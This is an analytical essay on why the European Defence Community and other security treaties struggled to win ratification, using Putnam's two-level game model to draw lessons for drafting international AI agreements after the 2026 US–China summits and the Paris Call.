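# Lessons from Failed Security Treaties for the Design of International AI Agreements

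## Ratification and the AI agreements under discussion

Governments, companies and researchers are discussing international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), ranging from a hotline between two capitals to a treaty that would forbid the development of the most capable systems. Diplomats write treaties, but in most democracies a legislature must approve a treaty before it can bind the country under international law. Legislatures sometimes refuse, and sometimes they never vote.

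Three twentieth-century treaties struggled to win ratification from legislatures. The European Defence Community, which six West European governments signed in 1952, would have merged much of their armed forces. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for using the oceans, including deep-seabed mining. The more ambitious AI proposals would also need legislatures' approval, so these histories bear on how to draft an AI agreement and whether a legislature would accept it.

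### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiation ends when the delegations adopt a final text. A government then signs the treaty, which formally endorses the text but usually does not yet oblige the government to carry it out. After signing, the government seeks approval at home. In the United States, the president sends the treaty to the Senate for "advice and consent", the constitutional term for the Senate's approval, which requires two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend.

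The next step is ratification, the act by which a state accepts the treaty's obligations, normally by handing over a formal document to its partners or to an official who keeps the records. The US president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents, and can still decline to do so at that point. Journalists often write, incorrectly, that the Senate ratifies treaties.

A treaty may bind nobody even after some states have ratified it. It becomes binding on its parties when it enters into force, which depends on conditions that the negotiators wrote into the text. A treaty between two states often enters into force when they exchange ratification documents. A treaty among many states may require a certain number of ratifications, or ratification by particular states. The ratification gap is the number or share of signatories that have not ratified, and it can persist for decades.

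Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for treaties, limits what states may do before a treaty enters into force. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for others to do so, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed".

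Article 18 requires much less than compliance. If governments signed a treaty capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model, a signatory that had not yet set up its inspectorate would not be in breach of Article 18. A signatory that rushed through a training run far above the cap in the months before the treaty took effect would have trouble defending itself, because the treaty's purpose was to prevent such models from existing. Many cases fall between these two, and international lawyers disagree about whether a breach requires bad faith or only the damaging act.

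A state can also easily abandon a treaty it has signed but not ratified. The Clinton administration signed the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, on the last day of 2000. The Bush administration abandoned it in May 2002 with a single letter telling the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party. The United States has also never ratified the Vienna Convention, which it signed in 1970, although American officials treat much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

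Governments can also choose instruments that avoid some of these stages. A US president can conclude an executive agreement, which may bind the country internationally, without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A political commitment is a promise between governments that has no legal force. It can take effect immediately, but a later government can drop it just as quickly.

### Two-level games

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam 1988) gives the standard account of why governments sign treaties that they then cannot deliver. In Putnam's account, a negotiator works at two levels at once. At Level I, the negotiator bargains with foreign governments over a tentative text. At Level II, the negotiator's own constituents decide whether to accept it. These constituents may be a legislature, but also a party, a ministry or an army whose cooperation the government needs.

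Foreign partners and domestic approvers constrain each other because both must accept the same text. A legislature can demand changes, and the US Senate often attaches conditions to its consent, but any substantive change has to go back to the foreign partners. The approvers therefore have something close to a yes-or-no choice.

A country's win-set is the set of agreements its domestic approvers would accept. A deal is possible only if the win-sets of all the necessary countries overlap. Putnam argued that the size of a win-set depends on domestic groups' preferences, the rules for approval, and the negotiators' tactics, such as winning over a reluctant constituency with a concession elsewhere.

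Of the approvers' preferences, their view of what will happen without an agreement probably matters most for AI. A senator who fears that uncontrolled development will end in catastrophe has reason to accept a demanding treaty, while one who thinks the United States will win an open race has little reason to accept any. Donald Trump expressed the second view in September 2026 when he said, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

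Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government reneges because it sees an advantage in doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep its word but cannot because its approvers have refused. The partner faces much the same result either way and may not be able to tell the two apart. This uncertainty does damage even before a vote, because a government that doubts the other side's ability to deliver will hesitate to make concessions of its own.

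A hypothetical example shows how much the voting rule can matter. Suppose a scale measures how much control over AI development a country hands to an international body, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The foreign partners will accept any deal from 40 to 90. Below 40, they think the body would be too weak to be worth joining, and above 90, they would be giving up too much control themselves.

In this example, each of the 100 US senators accepts any deal that hands over control up to a personal limit. If the senators are ranked from the highest limit to the lowest, the 51st accepts deals up to 50 and the 67th accepts deals up to 35. A simple majority would therefore accept any deal up to 50, but a two-thirds majority of the full Senate would accept only deals up to 35.

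| Control handed over | Foreign partners | Senate, if 67 votes are needed | Senate, if 51 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reject | Approves | Approves |
| 38 | Reject | Rejects | Approves |
| 45 | Accept | Rejects | Approves |
| 60 | Accept | Rejects | Rejects |

Under the two-thirds rule no deal passes, however well drafted, because the Senate's win-set stops at 35 and the partners' begins at 40. Under a simple majority, every deal from 40 to 50 passes, even though the senators' opinions are the same.

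The example also shows how involuntary defection happens. An American negotiator who wrongly puts the 67th senator's limit at 45 might sign at 44 in good faith. Some of the partners ratify the treaty, and the Senate then votes it down. To rescue it, someone has to change one side's limit. If a concession on another subject raised the 67th senator's limit from 35 to 42, deals between 40 and 42 would become possible. If the partners lowered their minimum to 33 instead, deals between 33 and 35 would become possible.

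Putnam drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's earlier point that a tight limit at home can help a negotiator win concessions from one with more freedom. In the simple-majority case, the partners might prefer a deal at 70, and the Americans can truthfully answer that nothing above 50 will be ratified. But each side has a motive to exaggerate its difficulties, so each discounts the other's claims and may mistake a real limit for a bluff.

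The model leaves out the fact that real treaties bundle many questions. A senator may object to the inspection clause while caring little about the overall degree of control. The model also leaves out the House of Representatives, which has its own limit and would have to approve an agreement if the United States took a simple-majority route. The more serious weakness is that nobody can observe a win-set directly, so saying that a failed treaty lay outside it explains nothing. The idea helps a drafter only if there are signs, visible before signature, of where the limit lies.

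### How treaties fail

Treaties can fail at different stages, and the damage depends on the stage. The French government proposed the European Defence Community in 1950, but the French National Assembly shelved the treaty in August 1954, after four of the other five signatories had approved it. The treaty never took effect because it required all six to ratify.

The test ban has far more support, with ratifications from most of the world's governments, but it is still not in force, so its full obligations do not yet bind anyone. Its negotiators listed 44 states with nuclear reactors or research programmes and required all of them to ratify before the treaty could take effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed without ratifying, and a few states on the list have not signed.

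The Law of the Sea Convention needed only 60 ratifications to enter into force, which it did in 1994. It now has about 170 parties, but the United States is not among them, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

How much each outcome would harm an AI agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. The Law of the Sea works tolerably without the United States because most of its rules are useful to the states that follow them, regardless of who else does. A cap on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, would not, because companies in the United States and China build most of those systems. If either country stayed outside, the others would be restraining themselves while the activity they feared continued elsewhere. That is an argument for requiring both countries to ratify before the agreement enters into force. The drawback, as the test ban shows, is that any state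 whose ratification is required can hold up the treaty for everyone.

### The families of AI agreement

The AI agreements under discussion in December 2026 fall into three families, which differ in how much they ask of a state.

Political commitments are by far the most common type of agreement. They include declarations of principle, dialogues between officials, and arrangements for governments to warn one another of accidents. All the AI agreements that governments reached at the autumn 2026 summits appear to be political commitments.

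Treaties that limit development would prohibit or cap certain work, for instance by restricting the computing power used for training. The furthest-reaching proposals, including a draft treaty published by researchers, aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. They would need verification, meaning ways for parties to check each other's compliance, and probably inspectors with access to data centres.

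In a joint development project, several states would build advanced AI together in a shared laboratory. This involves pooling, which means placing forces, resources or decisions that a state controlled alone under joint control. The European Defence Community would have pooled soldiers in the same way. The body in charge might be supranational, able to make decisions that bind member states without each one's consent.

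The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but does not limit what developers may build. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed at the opening. Signing did not make them parties, and the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. A binding AI treaty can therefore attract signatures from major governments when it does not restrict frontier development, though signing is easier than ratifying.

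### Washington and Shenzhen

Diplomacy between Washington and Beijing matters most for any limit on frontier AI. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected a fourth meeting at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in December.

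The Washington summit produced the firmer result. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In American documents the phrase now means AI in general, so a drafter who wants to regulate superintelligence in the stricter sense will have to define it.

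The Chinese Foreign Ministry and the US government both confirmed the channel in statements, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Chinese side added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The report found no major breakthrough in these steps, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship "more durable and institutionalized".

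*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had yet explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Some observers likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is apt on one legal point, because Washington and Moscow created their hotline in 1963 by a memorandum that needed no Senate vote.

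Expectations for the Shenzhen dialogue were modest but specific. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a reprint of that story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent speaks of testing advanced models "before their release" and of keeping human judgment in command. The same story reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

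The outcome of the meeting on 19 November is harder to establish because the American and Chinese accounts differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", but this was his own call and did not refer to military decisions. The only joint undertaking it reports is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the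 relationship as a whole.

The two accounts are compatible. Xi had spoken of human control in Washington as well, and a Chinese summary may leave out what an American minister chooses to stress. Still, an agreement that only one side has described is weak evidence of a shared obligation. Bessent's wording also shifted within the interview. In one sentence humans were to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes"; in another, the rule covered the launch of a "major military operation". Only the broader version would clearly cover a drone's choice of target.

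Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a second document in Shenzhen on the same day, a joint declaration that does not mention AI. Its four points, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), are reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and the reaffirmation that nobody can win a nuclear war. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin later said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, which is generally true of political commitments. The newspaper's summary of the day also quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were good.

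Earlier that day, Trump had given the Asia-Pacific leaders a different emphasis. He told them that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). In Putnam's model, the negotiator usually wants a deal and worries about the people at home, but in late 2026 the American negotiator was the first obstacle to a treaty limiting AI development.

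Commercial rivalry makes agreement harder still. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. Bessent maintained that competition would not affect the understanding on military use. That may be so, since neither side would fall behind in AI by keeping a human in the chain of command, but a limit on training would hold both back. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that it was far easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar point after the September summit, telling ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

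### Paris, Manchester and New York

Other governments have gone ahead without the two powers. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it together with ten companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. They promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

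The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) appears on the Dutch government's website as a "diplomatic statement". Its central claim is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Having companies sign alongside governments is consistent with that claim and involves the organisations that build the systems. It also means the document is not a treaty, since the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as an agreement between states. A company's signature on the Paris Call may affect its reputation, but it adds no obligation under international law.

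Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reported after the Paris meeting that it intended to take international AI norms to the G20. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan as Andy Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

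A compact reached in the G20 would probably be a political commitment, like the communiqués that normally conclude its summits, since the G20 has no founding treaty. The forum's advantage is that the United States and China both belong to it. But it usually decides by consensus, so a compact could go no further than the more reluctant of the two allowed.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to continue the effort. The timetable is short for a treaty. Each of the three treaties introduced above took more than a year to negotiate, and the Law of the Sea took nine years. A General Assembly resolution could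 meet the deadline without ratification, but it would not generally bind member states.

### Which of these would need a vote

The legal position of each initiative follows mostly from its form.

| Agreement | Stage in December 2026 | Legally binding? | Would a legislature have to vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments have announced it | Nothing published suggests so | No |
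| US–China understanding on military AI | Bessent has described it; the Chinese account omits it | Nothing published suggests so | No |
| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies have signed | No | No |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | Probably not, in a G20 text | Only if it became a treaty |
| UN framework | Call by the Secretary-General | Open | Yes for a convention, no for a resolution |
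| Treaty limiting frontier AI | Researchers have published drafts | Yes | Yes, in most democracies |
| Joint development project | Proposals | Probably, at least for its founding agreement | Very likely, for its powers or its budget |

Everything that governments had agreed by December 2026 sits close to zero on the invented scale of control, because they give up no decisions by setting up a hotline or promising to keep a human involved. Presidents could therefore settle such things in an afternoon. Their success is poor evidence about whether a legislature would accept real limits, since nobody has yet tested a win-set, the range of agreements a legislature would ratify.

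Joint projects could need legislative approval even without a treaty, because a shared laboratory needs money and parliaments vote on budgets. A treaty limiting frontier AI would certainly need approval if the United States joined by the constitutional treaty procedure, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both. Trump went to Shenzhen just after the Republicans had lost control of Congress in the midterm elections, and Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment", as quoted by The Korea Times. Schumer was attacking the summit and not any AI proposal, but his party would have to supply many of the votes for an AI treaty that Trump negotiated with Xi.

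## The European Defence Community, 1950 to 1954

On 27 May 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty for the European Defence Community, which would have removed most of their soldiers from national command. On 30 August 1954, the French National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, voted 319 to 264 to stop considering the treaty. Italy, the only other signatory that had not yet approved it, was waiting for France to decide.

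### The Pleven Plan

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States feared a Soviet attack in Europe and pressed its allies to accept West German troops. France had lived under German occupation until 1944, and its government did not want a German army. But it could not risk a quarrel with the United States, which was helping to pay for French rearmament. Jean Monnet, who ran the French planning office, had devised a plan that spring to pool Europe's coal and steel under a common authority. He now proposed to do the same with soldiers, and his proposal became the basis for the European Defence Community.

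Prime Minister Pleven put the idea to the Assembly on 24 October. Pleven (1950), in *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army*, called for a single European minister of defence with a common budget. National contingents would join "at the level of the smallest possible unit", which would leave no German formation large enough to act alone. Pleven ruled out German divisions and a German defence ministry because either would eventually produce a national army. States that already had armies, including France, would keep command of the forces they did not contribute. West Germany had no army, so all its soldiers would serve under the European minister.

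Pleven also conceded that the plan had come too early. The government had hoped that people would get used to a European community through coal and steel before anyone raised the "extremely delicate issue of common defence", but events had left it no choice. The Assembly approved the declaration on the condition that no German army or high command be allowed, as Gabr (2014) recounts in *The Domestic and Ideational Sources of the European Defence Community's Defeat*.

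The Americans disliked the plan at first. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought it hasty and unrealistic, and General Eisenhower, soon to command NATO's forces in Europe, expected it to divide the allies. By July 1951 both supported it. Drawing on French, British and American archives, Dwan (1996) argues in the Oxford thesis *An Uncommon Community* that French officials had wanted American support all along. In Dwan's account, they were seeking a leading place in the Western alliance and seriously considered what the treaty would do to France only after they had signed it.

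### How West Germany won equal treatment

Formal negotiations opened in Paris in February 1951. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had strong bargaining power because the allies wanted West German soldiers. His government opposed any clause that treated members unequally, and over fifteen months it removed most of what had made the plan attractive to French deputies.

| | Pleven Plan, October 1950 | Treaty, May 1952 |
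|---|---|---|
| Executive | One European minister of defence | A board of nine |
| Largest national army unit | The "smallest possible" | About 13,000 men in peacetime |
| French forces in Europe | Only a part would join | Nearly all would join |
| German defence ministry | Ruled out | Accepted |
| German share of the army | About a fifth | About a third |

The figures for the German share come from Gabr and are based on plans for 14 French and 12 German divisions. The treaty called its national units *groupements*, but with 13,000 men each, they were effectively divisions. The historian Mourlon-Druol, of the European University Institute, adds that the single executive France first proposed would very probably have been French. France had no such prospect with the nine-member board.

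The change in the third row caused the French government the most trouble at home. If France kept part of its army outside the European army while West Germany put in everything, the two would not be equal. France would not accept West Germany having forces of its own, so the negotiators made France put in almost everything too. A Gaullist deputy complained that France was dissolving its own army to contain German nationalism. In two-level game terms, every clause that moved the text into the German win-set moved it away from the terms on which the Assembly had welcomed the plan.

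### What the treaty would have done

Article 1, in the translation printed in the U.S. Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), created a community "supranational in character" with common institutions, common armed forces and a common budget. Members could no longer recruit national forces, except troops for their overseas territories, for Berlin and Austria, and for United Nations missions, as well as some warships, their police and a bodyguard for the head of state. All other troops would wear a common uniform. Units up to the size of a *groupement* would have a single nationality, and the army corps above them would normally mix nationalities under an integrated staff.

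The nine-member executive, the Commissariat, would take decisions by majority, with at least four votes in favour. Its members would serve for six years, no more than two could come from one country, and none could accept instructions from a government. The Commissariat would direct training, draft the budget, place arms contracts and decide where troops were stationed. It would also license military research and the production, import and export of war materials. The list of controlled items included atomic weapons, so France would have needed the Commissariat's permission to develop its own bomb. The Community's court could fine offenders up to fifty times the value of the goods.

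A Council with one minister from each country oversaw the Commissariat, and its voting rules determined how much control each government lost. Some decisions needed unanimity, including directives to the Commissariat, the total budget, each state's contribution, and the size and structure of the forces. Others needed a two-thirds majority, such as the division of spending within the agreed total. The rest needed a simple majority.

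The treaty weighted votes on the larger decisions by what each state contributed. For the first years, it fixed the weights at 3 each for France, West Germany and Italy, 2 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 1 for Luxembourg. A two-thirds majority required at least 10 of the 14 votes, or the support of any five states. West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands had exactly 10, so together they could outvote France on how to divide the common budget. But they needed French consent to raise France's contribution or change the plan for the forces.

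National parliaments lost more power than national governments did. Once the Council had fixed a country's contribution, that country's government had to ensure the sum appeared in the national budget. A Community assembly drawn from national parliaments could propose cuts and, by a two-thirds vote, dismiss the whole Commissariat, but for French deputies these powers were a poor substitute for their annual vote on the French army.

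The treaty also tied the new army closely to NATO, which would gain the use of German troops even though West Germany was not a member. Once units were ready, they would be at the disposal of NATO's supreme commander, an American general, who would have full powers over them in wartime. The Commissariat needed the Council's unanimous approval to station troops against the commander's recommendations.

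To approve the treaty, deputies who only wanted German help against the Soviet Union also had to accept a first step towards a European federation. Article 38 required the assembly to study a democratically elected parliament and a federal or confederal structure for Europe. Italian negotiators had pressed for this article, according to the UEF, a federalist association. The treaty was also to last 50 years and had no withdrawal clause.

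### Two years without a vote

In February 1952, before the government signed the treaty, the Assembly debated the negotiations and, as Gabr relates, gave the government a mandate with several conditions. It demanded that Britain take a full part, that the Community be purely defensive, that France and West Germany settle their dispute over the Saar, a coal-rich border territory, and that nobody recruit German troops before the Assembly had ratified the treaty. Prime Minister Edgar Faure obtained even this mandate only by making it a vote of confidence, so that his government would have to resign if it lost.

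Three months later France signed a treaty that Britain had not joined, with the Saar still in dispute. According to CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, the government did not submit the ratification bill to the Assembly until 29 January 1953, eight months after the signature. Eight months after the coal and steel treaty was signed, the Assembly had already approved it.

By then René Mayer was prime minister and depended on Gaullist votes. The Gaullists followed General Charles de Gaulle and detested the treaty. To win them over, Mayer replaced Robert Schuman, the foreign minister who had signed it, and promised to negotiate additional protocols protecting French control of French forces. The Gaullists brought Mayer down anyway in May 1953, over financial policy. France then had no government for 36 days, until Joseph Laniel formed one.

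Laniel's government held another debate in November 1953 and again tied it to a vote of confidence. It survived by a slim majority on a motion too vague to commit anyone to ratification. On 14 December the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told NATO ministers in Paris that if the Community failed, the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its basic policy. Laniel still did not call a vote on ratification. In May 1954 the French army lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, and in June his government fell.

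Delay also harmed the partners. The Western powers had agreed in Bonn to end their occupation of West Germany, but only once the defence treaty took effect. Adenauer warned privately that the French delay was damaging his authority, according to Dwan. On 2 July he announced that he would accept no further changes before France ratified.

### Brussels and the vote of 30 August

The new prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, had promised to end the war in Indochina and settle the question of the treaty. He ended the war on 21 July and sent the other five governments a protocol of changes to the treaty on 14 August. The protocol would have given each state a veto over the Commissariat's decisions for eight years. It would also have limited the mixing of national forces to troops stationed in West Germany, so units in France would have remained French.

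Three Gaullist ministers resigned because they thought the protocol conceded too much to the treaty. France's partners, meeting Mendès France in Brussels in the third week of August, rejected it because it left so little of the treaty intact. They also objected that such large changes might have to go back to the four parliaments that had approved the 1952 text, and French officials themselves doubted that this could be avoided. Martin Herz, who followed the treaty at the US embassy in Paris, had already calculated that removing the supranational clauses would lose Mendès France more votes on the left than it gained him on the right.

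Mendès France returned without concessions and put the original treaty to the Assembly. He neither recommended it nor made the vote a matter of confidence. Jules Moch, a former Socialist defence minister, opened the debate on 28 August with a hostile report for the foreign affairs committee. According to *Spirited Appeal For Rejection*, a news agency report in the Papers Past archive of New Zealand newspapers, a supporter of the treaty then moved to postpone the debate to 21 September so that talks with the partners could resume.

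As CVCE's *Débats de l'Assemblée nationale du 30 août 1954* explains, the opponents answered the supporters' manoeuvre with a *question préalable*, a motion to reject a bill without debating it. Mendès France persuaded both sides to withdraw their motions, but the next day a supporter revived the call for postponement and the opponents reintroduced theirs. The rules allowed one speaker on each side. Édouard Herriot, a former prime minister in his eighties, spoke for the opponents and told the deputies that the treaty would mean the end of France. The vote took little more than half an hour.

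| Group | For dropping the treaty | For continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Communists and allies | All | None |
| Gaullists | Almost all | A few |
| Socialists | 53 | 50 |
| Radicals (centre) | About half | About half |
| Independents and other conservatives | A minority | A majority |
| Popular Republicans (Christian Democrats, MRP) | Very few | Almost all |

The Communists and Gaullists, who both opposed the treaty, had about 170 deputies between them, so roughly 150 of the 319 votes that defeated the treaty must have come from parties that regularly took part in governments. The Socialist leadership had ordered its deputies to support the treaty. Mendès France and his ministers did not vote.

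### Testing the explanations

Accounts of the vote give several causes, and most of these contributed to the outcome. The dates and the other votes of the period help show how much each one mattered.

Mourlon-Druol's first explanation for the treaty's failure is that the fear behind the plan had faded. Stalin died in March 1953 and the Korean armistice followed in July, after which German troops seemed less necessary. But the French Assembly had attached its conditions in February 1952, and the government had held back the treaty for eight months while Stalin was alive and the war was going on. The Belgian Senate was still debating the treaty in March 1954, a year after Stalin's death, and approved it. Less fear may have freed some hesitant deputies to vote against the treaty, but it cannot have caused the original reluctance. Gabr dismisses the explanation because mainly Communists raised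 it in debate and Mendès France had refused to count Communist votes when forming a government. That goes too far, because Communist votes counted like any others on 30 August.

The general election of June 1951 is a better candidate. It weakened the Popular Republicans and the Socialists and brought in more than a hundred Gaullists. Yet the new Assembly approved the coal and steel treaty on 13 December 1951, despite what CVCE's *Ratification of the Treaty establishing the ECSC in France* (1958) calls the "resolute opposition" of Gaullists and Communists. There was therefore still a majority for a supranational treaty six months after the election. The election left the government with fewer votes to spare, but the government knew this when it signed the Defence Community treaty, because the new deputies had been sitting for almost a year.

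Deputies were troubled by the loss of sovereignty over the army, and the same vote shows that sovereignty in general was not the obstacle. Moch complained in his report that France would lose control of its military budget, the appointment of its officers and its ability to keep order overseas. *Paris from EDC to WEU* (1957) notes that none of France's earlier agreements had affected its rank as one of the West's "big three". This treaty would have, because Britain and the United States would have kept their own armies while France gave up most of its own. France was also fighting in Indochina, and under the treaty could have withdrawn troops from the European army for an overseas emergency only if NATO's supreme commander agreed.

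Many deputies said that they could not bear to see Germans in uniform again. Yet four months after the August vote, the same Assembly reluctantly allowed West Germany a national army, inside NATO and the looser Western European Union. According to Time's *France Reluctant Yes*, the deputies first rejected the arrangement by 280 to 259, and then a group of 115 moderates chose which of its members would switch their votes so that it would pass. Hostility to German rearmament probably accounts for many Socialist votes in August. But a majority was willing to accept a German army when France kept its own, so German rearmament cannot explain the August defeat by itself.

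Britain's absence matters less than the conditions of 1952 suggest. Winston Churchill praised the European army but declined to have Britain join it. In April 1954 Britain signed an agreement to cooperate with the Community and promised to keep troops on the Continent. This met part of the French demand but won over few opponents. Gabr read the debates and found that no speaker in four years devoted a speech to Britain alone.

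American pressure has a larger place in the literature. Uribe Henao's *The Failure of the European Defense Community and Europe's Path to Dependence* (2025) treats it and growing French opposition as the two forces that decided the outcome. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* reports that American pressure irritated deputies who did not want to be told what to do. The timing limits this explanation too, because Laniel could not find a clear majority in November 1953, a month before Dulles's threat.

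Dwan's archival evidence suggests that the threat failed mainly because few people in the French foreign ministry believed it. In June 1954 Congress revived a proposal to cut off military aid to Europe from December until the Community began. French diplomats judged that Congress's real aim was to get German soldiers, and that it would accept another way of getting them. They also noticed that Washington could hardly abandon France as long as it was committed to a European army. By August the allies had become cautious about pressing at all. Papers Past's *N.A.T.O. Grows In Importance* reports that NATO governments held back comment during the debate to avoid seeming to influence it.

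### Whether the treaty was lost from the start

Historians disagree about when, if ever, the treaty could have passed. Dwan summarises one school of integration theory, which holds that states merge their powers gradually, beginning with matters that few voters care about. On that view, an army was the wrong place to start in 1950, and Pleven had said something similar when he proposed the army. Gabr also suggests that the defeat had deep roots in a French idea of the nation that excluded a shared army.

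Mourlon-Druol gives more weight to timing. The international situation, the membership of the Assembly and the text had all changed since the plan was first welcomed, two of them before the treaty was signed. If that is right, delay made a difficult vote harder to win.

Dwan focuses on the officials rather than the deputies. In this account, senior diplomats backed the plan in 1950 because it promised France a leading role in the alliance, and turned against it to protect that role once Monnet's circle began to treat the plan as the foundation of a federal Europe. By the summer of 1954 they were advising Mendès France on how to escape from the treaty without appearing to reject it, and the result was a "deliberate, managed" rejection. The archives are good evidence of what the foreign ministry wanted but weaker evidence about the vote, since diplomats could discourage a prime minister from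 fighting for the treaty but could not produce the 319 votes against it.

Others blame the prime minister, Mendès France. The treaty's supporters believed at the time that he could have carried it had he really tried. He was politically strong that August. On the 10th the Assembly gave him wide powers over the economy by 362 votes to 90, according to Papers Past's *French Premier Scores Two Victories In Parliament*. But the Popular Republicans voted for him that day and the Communists abstained, so the vote is poor evidence of whether he could have passed a treaty that divided his own supporters. The Amicale du MRP, an association of Popular Republican veterans with old grievances, even claims that opposition to the treaty was all that united the majority that had put him in office.

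*Showing Ideas as Causes* (Parsons, 2002) similarly argues that Western Europe built such strong common institutions later in the 1950s because of leaders with particular ideas, and that economic interdependence alone would not have led there. If so, it mattered a good deal who held office in France between 1952 and 1954. Schuman had believed in the treaty, while Mendès France thought it was damaging the alliance and wanted to be rid of the question.

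The vote count gives this view some support. If 28 of the 319 deputies who backed the motion had opposed it, it would have failed by one vote. In December Mendès France staked his government on German rearmament, and enough deputies changed sides within a week to reverse the result. If he had done the same in August, he might have won those 28 votes. But defeating the motion would only have allowed the debate to continue. The treaty itself would still have needed a majority, and then had to go to the upper house. The deputies in December were also reacting to the alarm that their August vote had caused abroad.

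The treaty's best chance probably came in the second half of 1952, when Schuman was still foreign minister, the Korean War was still being fought, and governments did not yet need Gaullist support to stay in office. Nobody can be sure it would have passed even then, because no government put it to a vote in the Assembly at the time. By August 1954 defeat was likely under any prime minister, and Mendès France's neutrality made it close to certain.

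### The signs before August 1954

Much of this was visible well before the vote, and some of it before the signature. The earliest sign was the formal resolution of February 1952, in which the Assembly set out its conditions. The government signed the treaty in May without having obtained two of them, British membership and a settlement of the Saar.

The next warning sign was France's delay in seeking ratification. Article 132 provided that if any signatory had not ratified within six months, the governments that had would consult on what to do. That period ran out in November 1952, before France had even submitted the bill. France took eight months to submit it, which suggests that the government doubted it had a majority. Its demand for additional protocols in early 1953 was an equally clear warning, because France was seeking to change a treaty that it had itself proposed and signed.

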